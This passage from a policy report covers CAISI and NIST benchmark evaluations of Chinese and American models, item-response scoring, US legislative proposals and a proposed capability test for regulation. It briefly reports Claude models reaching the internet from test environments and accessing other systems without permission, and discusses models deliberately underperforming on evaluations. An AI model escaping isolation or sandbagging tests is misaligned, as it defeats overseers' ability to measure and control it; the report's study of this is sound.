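CAISI also evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but behind leading American models at hacking and software tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. On problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, it scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. To judge how far behind it was overall, readers had to decide how much weight to give each test.

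### An overall score and a lag in months

CAISI began combining benchmark results into a single score in 2026, when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas (CAISI, 2026). Two of the benchmarks used tasks that developers should not have been able to train on. These were the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating software from one programming language to another.

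| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
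| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **Overall score** | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall score uses a simpler form of item response theory than the ECI:

Chance of success = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is the same function as in the ECI's formula, θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of a single task. The ECI has to work from average scores on whole benchmarks, but CAISI runs the tests itself and can use the result of each task. CAISI leaves out the slope, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. It gives equal weight to the five areas and to the benchmarks within each area.

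CAISI converts θ to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are higher by a factor of:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, and Opus 4.6, which is rated 199 points above DeepSeek's model, about 76%. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, but by small margins on tests where both scored well. Most of its deficit comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

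CAISI then looked for the date when the leading American model had been about as good as DeepSeek's. The closest match was GPT-5, so CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind. By CAISI's reading, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report suggest a lag of only two months. CAISI says it committed to its tests before seeing any results, which would rule out picking those on which DeepSeek did badly, but outsiders still can't rerun PortBench.

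CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. It rated the model's overall capability equal to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its hacking ability equal to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai, the Chinese company that developed GLM-5.2, had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding.

The gap shrank from eight months to six probably mostly because GLM-5.2 did better on hacking tasks and the benchmarks changed, so the smaller gap is not evidence that China was catching up. The overall score for GLM-5.2 no longer included ARC-AGI-2. Outside hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were too close to separate on any of the seven benchmarks. On PortBench, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8%.

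### How CAISI runs the tests

CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models much as NIST tests face recognition software. It downloaded GLM-5.2's parameters and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled, but it had to query OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services. For the capability tests, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that ordinary customers can't use, with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower the scores.

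Every model used the same basic agent software and the same budget on a given task. CAISI measures the budget in weighted tokens. An output token counts in full, each new input token counts as 0.23, and all input, including text that the model reads again, counts as another 0.02 per token. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and receives 400,000 tokens of new input, but rereads its record so often that its total input reaches 20 million:

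300,000 + (0.23 × 400,000) + (0.02 × 20,000,000) = 792,000

That is within the one-million limit for a PortBench task. A plain count of tokens would have been more than 20 million, mostly from rereading, which takes little compute.

Small choices still affected the results. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to check that it had set up the model correctly.

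The centre had less time with Kimi K3 and less access to it. It tested the model jointly with the UK AI Security Institute shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's parameters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which has 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved this on 20 of the flaws on average.

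The two institutes also gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so the result is a better guide to attacks on weakly protected companies than on well-protected ones.

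UK AISI and CAISI based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider margin of error than other models. Benchmark results can also differ between reports. UK AISI and CAISI list GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier listed it at 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9.

### The choice of comparison models

Lutnick said the first DeepSeek evaluation made it clear that "American AI dominates", but that depends on which American models are compared. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) points out that the four American models tested did not include xAI's Grok, which others had found to generate misinformation and hateful language. Grok's absence matters most for the comparisons of safeguards and political bias.

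The four also included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, like DeepSeek's models. In the results that CAISI published with its Kimi K2 evaluation, gpt-oss beat DeepSeek V3.1 on the two hacking benchmarks and lost to it on the other six. The American lead in 2025 was therefore in closed models and did not extend to models that people could run on their own machines.

Cost comparisons depend even more on which models are chosen. In 2025 NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 CAISI excluded American models that did much worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks compared. CAISI's rule is explicit, but it would exclude a model with a high price per token even if that model was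 cheap to use because it solved tasks in few tokens.

CAISI's neutrality is also in question, because its mandate includes promoting American technology. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap in CAISI's chart with the roughly constant gap in an independent index. Still, CAISI's eight-month estimate is fairly close to others. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek's own technical paper reports a lag of about three to six months. That is closer to CAISI's estimate than the two months CAISI inferred from DeepSeek's benchmarks.

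### Guidance for other testers

NIST's guidance covers how to run and report a test, and leaves the choice of test to the evaluator. The main document is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The draft, which is voluntary, covers three stages: deciding what to measure and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), came from researchers who study the reliability of AI agents.

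NIST published the finished report NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, on 17 February 2026. It separates two quantities that testers often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions that the test could have included. ExecutiveGov notes that the two can differ and need separate calculations.

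A score of 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points as an estimate of generalised accuracy. The standard error would not change if the model got the same 70 questions right every time it took the test, even though its benchmark accuracy would then not vary.

The report recommends generalised linear mixed models, a standard statistical method. A simple version is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ + b

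Here p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, θ is its ability, and b is how easy the question is. The method treats each b as a random draw from a wider population of questions and estimates how much they vary. CAISI's overall score uses the same formula, but with difficulty in place of easiness and without the random draws. The method lets testers work out how much of the uncertainty comes from the selection of questions and how much from inconsistent answers. It also identifies unusually hard questions, which are worth checking for mistakes.

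NIST tried the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This gain depends on the method's assumptions being right. A better error bar also does not correct for questions that poorly represent the ability a benchmark is named after.

CAISSI's latest draft, NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, covers how to test for uplift, the improvement in people's performance at a task when they have a model's help. Uplift is a closer measure of the risk of misuse than a model's score on its own. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

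### NIST's other testing programmes

In July 2026 another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched AITE, a programme for testing AI models on data that their developers have not seen. It is the closest successor to the face recognition tests. It will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hidden data makes memorised answers much less of a problem, but AITE is a place to run tests and has not produced a general capability scale.

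NIST has also experimented with the Contextual Robustness Index, which combines different kinds of evidence about one system. The index is part of ARIA, a programme that studies how AI systems behave in realistic use. After a first pilot, NIST was still working out how to weight the parts of the index and account for their uncertainty in the result. In August 2026, NIST asked people who run evaluations and businesses that rely on them to comment on AI 200-2, a draft framework for organising AI tests (NIST, 2026).

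## Could a standard capability benchmark replace compute in the rules?

Regulators could use a standard benchmark instead of compute to decide what a developer must do about a finished model. A benchmark is much less suited to deciding which models to test, because regulators have to make that choice before the models have scores. US policy is moving towards more testing, but politicians have so far said more about who should run the tests than about what scale to use.

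### The case for a public standard

Legislators who set compute thresholds mostly care about what models can do, and use FLOP only as a proxy. With a public standard, a neutral tester would test every model under the same protocol, on tasks no developer had seen, and publish the results on a scale that stayed comparable from year to year. The law could then set thresholds by score instead of compute.

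A law based on a capability benchmark wouldn't need an official figure for algorithmic efficiency. A model that can break into a hospital's network is about as dangerous in 2028 as in 2023, even if it takes much less compute to train, unless hospitals improve their defences. A capability test would also pick up the effects of reinforcement learning and distillation, regardless of how the law classified the compute used for them.

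A standard benchmark would also help developers whose large models turned out to be weak. They could cite their scores instead of having to build a case from their own evidence, as they do under the AI Act. A shared test would also help settle disputes that now depend on which benchmarks each side chooses, such as the one over how far DeepSeek was behind American developers.

### Proposals in Washington

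The closest thing to a capability trigger in US policy covers only hacking. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies had until 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The NSA's director decides which models qualify, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The order gives NIST's director only a consulting role.

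The consequences of qualifying are mild. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a voluntary framework and advises developers to allow for a government access period of up to 30 days in their release plans. It also says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. The order ties a legal label to measured capability, which no compute threshold does. But the test is classified, so it can't serve as a public standard, because outsiders can't use it to compare models or check whether the NSA applies it evenly.

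A draft bill in the House of Representatives, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give NIST's AI centre a firmer legal basis. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the centre's director would oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the centre would also certify "independent verification organizations" to audit whether large developers comply with the bill's transparency requirements. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft includes a voluntary federal testing programme and would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

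In July, two of the draft's backers introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). But an audit of transparency doesn't test capability, and two companies could both pass one while measuring their models in quite different ways.

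Some senators wanted to go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators sought a legal duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models. To use that power, the government would have needed a standard for identifying unsafe models. On 16 September, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged Senate leaders to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent evaluations, but it didn't specify what the evaluators should measure.

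The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A Republican objection then blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks* (Belmore, 2026).

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan is more favorable to measurement than to regulation. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of AI policies, lists evaluations and national security assessments among the plan's priorities. The plan also suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, but it does not propose a common scale.

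### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

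The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they would write the standards rather than NIST or Congress. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

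Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since said that a discussion about perplexity could further the signatories' promise in the accord to establish standards, according to a quotation in Don't Worry About the Vase. Kaplan's objections came less than two weeks later. Two signatories therefore disagree about the main measure that either has offered for a common limit, and the accord, as Mascellino describes it, has no neutral body to decide between them.

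### A possible design

A workable standard could score models separately on several task families, such as hacking, biology and chemistry, AI research, and evading monitoring. A single average could hide a dangerous ability in one of them. For example, a model rated 1,300 in hacking and 900 in the other three would average only 1,000.

CAISI's scale, on which a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of success by ten, would work for each family. Legislators would also need a threshold on it that they can understand. They might set the hacking threshold at the rating where models complete a 20-hour attack on a simulated company network in half their attempts. Experts would still have to judge how well the simulation represents real attacks, but the public could understand what the threshold meant.

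Suppose that each family has 200 sealed tasks, and that the tester replaces 50 of them every year. The 150 that stay are anchor tasks, which connect one year's scale to the next. Open-weight models make useful anchors too, because the tester can keep a copy and run it again years later. If such a model solves 50% of the anchor tasks but only 36% of the new ones, the new tasks must be harder, since the model hasn't changed:

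400 × log₁₀[(0.50/0.50) / (0.36/0.64)] ≈ 100 points

The tester would rate the new tasks 100 points higher, so later models wouldn't look weaker just because the test had become harder. Chance alone could move one model's result on 50 tasks by about 100 points either way, so the tester would need many reference models. The tester would also have to keep adding stronger ones, because a model from 2024 that fails every new task gives no information about how hard those tasks are.

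Each submitted model would take the test twice. In the fixed condition, every model gets the same agent software and budget, so the results are comparable. In the maximum-effort condition, the tester uses the best available software, a much larger budget and a version of the model without safeguards. The legal trigger should use the maximum-effort score, because a capable attacker wouldn't limit themselves to standard software. GPT-6 Astra's two sets of results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the two scores could differ.

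### One model's path through the test

Suppose a developer plans to train a model called Osprey using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the registration threshold, so the developer notifies the regulator before training starts and agrees to protect the model's weights. The tester runs a short version of the test at the end of pretraining and again during reinforcement learning. Both times, Osprey scores well below every legal threshold.

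The developer then loads the finished model onto isolated servers at the testing centre, so the tasks don't reach the developer and the weights don't reach anyone else. For simplicity, assume that every hacking task has a difficulty of 1,100. If p is the share of tasks solved, the rating is:

Rating = 1,100 + 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

| Condition | Tasks solved | Rating | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
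| Fixed | 96 of 200 (48%) | 1,086 | 1,037 to 1,135 |
| Maximum effort | 124 of 200 (62%) | 1,185 | 1,135 to 1,235 |

The legal line for hacking is 1,150, inside the range for maximum effort. The law has to specify in advance whether a model in that position is covered. If it covered only models whose whole range was above the line, a model with a true rating of 1,185 would be missed nearly three times in four. If it covered any model whose range reached the line, a model with a true rating of 1,100 would be covered about half the time. A legislature that worried more about missing a dangerous model would choose the broader rule, which would cover Osprey.

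Osprey's developer must now have an outside auditor test the model's safeguards against hacking before release, and must report serious incidents. It has no extra duties for biology and chemistry, where Osprey's whole range is below the line. The developer can ask for a retest on a reserve set of tasks, but the tester pools both results rather than keeping the better one. If Osprey solved 116 of the 200 reserve tasks, its pooled rating would be 1,170, with a range of about 1,135 to 1,205, so it would still be covered. A major update to the model would require another test.

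### Capability is known late

Osprey was scored only after its developer had built it, and a dangerous model can cause harm before anyone releases it. Mascellino connects the accord's language on hacking to four such incidents, in which Claude models reached the internet from testing environments and then accessed other organisations' systems without permission. A capability test can therefore be dangerous itself if the tester doesn't isolate the model.

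The best reply is to have some duties apply when a developer plans to train a model, rather than when the model reaches a certain score. A developer can secure its weights and isolate its test environments before it knows how capable the model will be, and tests during training can detect a steady rise in capability before the model reaches the threshold. Those tests would help less if an ability appeared suddenly between two of them, or if the model hid it.

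Tests also cover only what their designers thought to look for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that models trained at greater scale may have new dangerous abilities that evaluations miss. Regulators can at least use compute to identify an unusually large model without having to guess what it might do. This is a good reason to keep some trigger that doesn't depend on a list of known dangers.

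### A low score would be worth money

A legal threshold on capability, like one on loss, would give developers a reason to make their models do badly on the benchmark. Volkswagen responded to a similar incentive by programming diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and switch on their full pollution controls only then. Researchers exposed the problem in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road.

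Testers could also compare the sealed results with evidence from ordinary use. Companies want customers to know how good their models are, so it would look odd if Osprey's developer advertised coding results typical of a model rated 1,250 while Osprey's hacking rating was 1,000. A 250-point difference means the odds of success differ by a factor of about four.

The explanation could be innocent, since a developer may have removed hacking material from the training data to make the model safer. To find out, the tester could briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks, which should restore a hidden ability much faster than it teaches a new one. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the tester should count the ability as present whatever the explanation, because anyone could do the same training.

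Fines and whistleblower protections would discourage companies from deliberately getting low scores on the benchmark. But they wouldn't deter a model from underperforming of its own accord, and testers have no sure way to rule that out.

### Tests age quickly

FrontierMath's Tier 4 was saturated after only 14 months, and a legislature can easily take longer than that to pass a law. The legislature's best option is to set the capability scale, the threshold and the testing body's powers in law, and let that body replace the tasks. The capability threshold would need revision less often than a compute threshold, because better training methods don't change the level of capability it represents.

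Saturation is also less of a problem for a legal test than for a leaderboard. A leaderboard needs tasks hard enough to rank the best models, while a legal test needs most of its tasks near the legal threshold. If a new model solves all 200 tasks, the test can't show exactly how capable it is, but the model is clearly covered by the rules. Saturation becomes a problem again once every leading model is above the threshold and legislators want a second, higher one for stricter duties.

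### Secret tasks and political testers

Sealed tasks make it hard for outsiders to find mistakes, and FrontierMath shows that even expert authors make many. Publishing the 50 retired tasks each year would let anyone check them and challenge past results. Publication wouldn't work for some biology and chemistry tasks because they could help people cause harm. The tester could instead let outside specialists examine those tasks under a duty of confidentiality.

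A government tester might also come under pressure to favour domestic companies or punish a company that has annoyed the administration. NIST's AI centre already has a mandate to promote American technology. The House draft would write the centre into law, which would protect it from abolition by executive order but wouldn't make it independent. DLA Piper reports that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint its director.

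Automatic scoring and rules published in advance would leave less room for favouritism. A second tester in another country, with its own sealed tasks on the same scale, would make favouritism easier to detect. The American and British institutes have already tested Kimi K3 together. If each rating had a margin of 50 points, a gap of more than about 70 between the two ratings would need explaining. The harder problem is that a government could ignore an inconvenient score, which no test design can prevent.

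### Revenue and research spending

Entity-based regulation covers a developer because of its size or activities rather than because of one model. The House draft defines large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. California already combines the same revenue figure with a compute threshold.

Revenue is simple to check in audited accounts, and a company can't reduce it by relabelling part of a training run. A revenue threshold also exempts small companies. But revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a company's models are, because a developer with wealthy investors could train a frontier model before selling anything.

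Spending on AI research would be a better trigger because it reflects a developer's effort to build stronger systems. It includes the cost of experiments, synthetic data and teacher models, which cause many problems in compute accounting. Companies could move costs between departments or subsidiaries, but accountants have long dealt with that problem in tax law.

Either trigger suits duties that apply to the whole company, such as protecting weights, reporting incidents and controlling how staff use unreleased models. But a regulator cannot use either one to identify which of the company's models needs stronger safeguards.

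### The EU's other criteria

The AI Act already lets the European Commission look beyond compute. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or indirect signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
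- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

The list mixes measures of capability with measures of exposure. This is reasonable, since a fault in a widely used model can harm more people. But the Act gives no weights or thresholds for most of the items. The Commission can therefore respond to a small but dangerous model, but the model's provider can't easily predict whether the Commission will do so.

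A public benchmark could make this route more predictable without a new Act. Article 51 already allows the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators as technology changes. The Commission could announce, for example, that it would normally designate any model with a hacking rating above 1,150.

### A compute line followed by a test

Heim and Koessler's filter becomes more precise if a standard test follows it. Developers whose models crossed a low compute threshold would have to register and submit the model for testing, and most of what happened next would depend on the result. The threshold could then be fairly crude, because the developer of a harmless model that crossed it would have to submit the model for a test rather than meet every duty for dangerous models.

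Testing every new model above 10²⁵ FLOP looks manageable. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 37 such models a year until the end of 2028. If a full test cost $1 million, which is only a guess, testing them all would cost about $37 million a year. That is a lot for NIST's AI centre, whose whole 2026 budget may be around $55 million. The law could charge developers a fee instead, which would be much less of a burden for them because training a model at 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $13 million.

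Regulators would still have to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improved. Each reduction would bring in many more models, so the tester would need a short, inexpensive screening test to clear the weak ones.

A distilled model could stay below even a low compute threshold, so the rule would need another criterion for deciding which models to test. A regulator could require a test for any model trained on the outputs of a covered model, or for any model whose public benchmark results were close to those of covered models. The benchmark criterion would help because developers don't always disclose which teacher model they used, but they usually publish good benchmark results.
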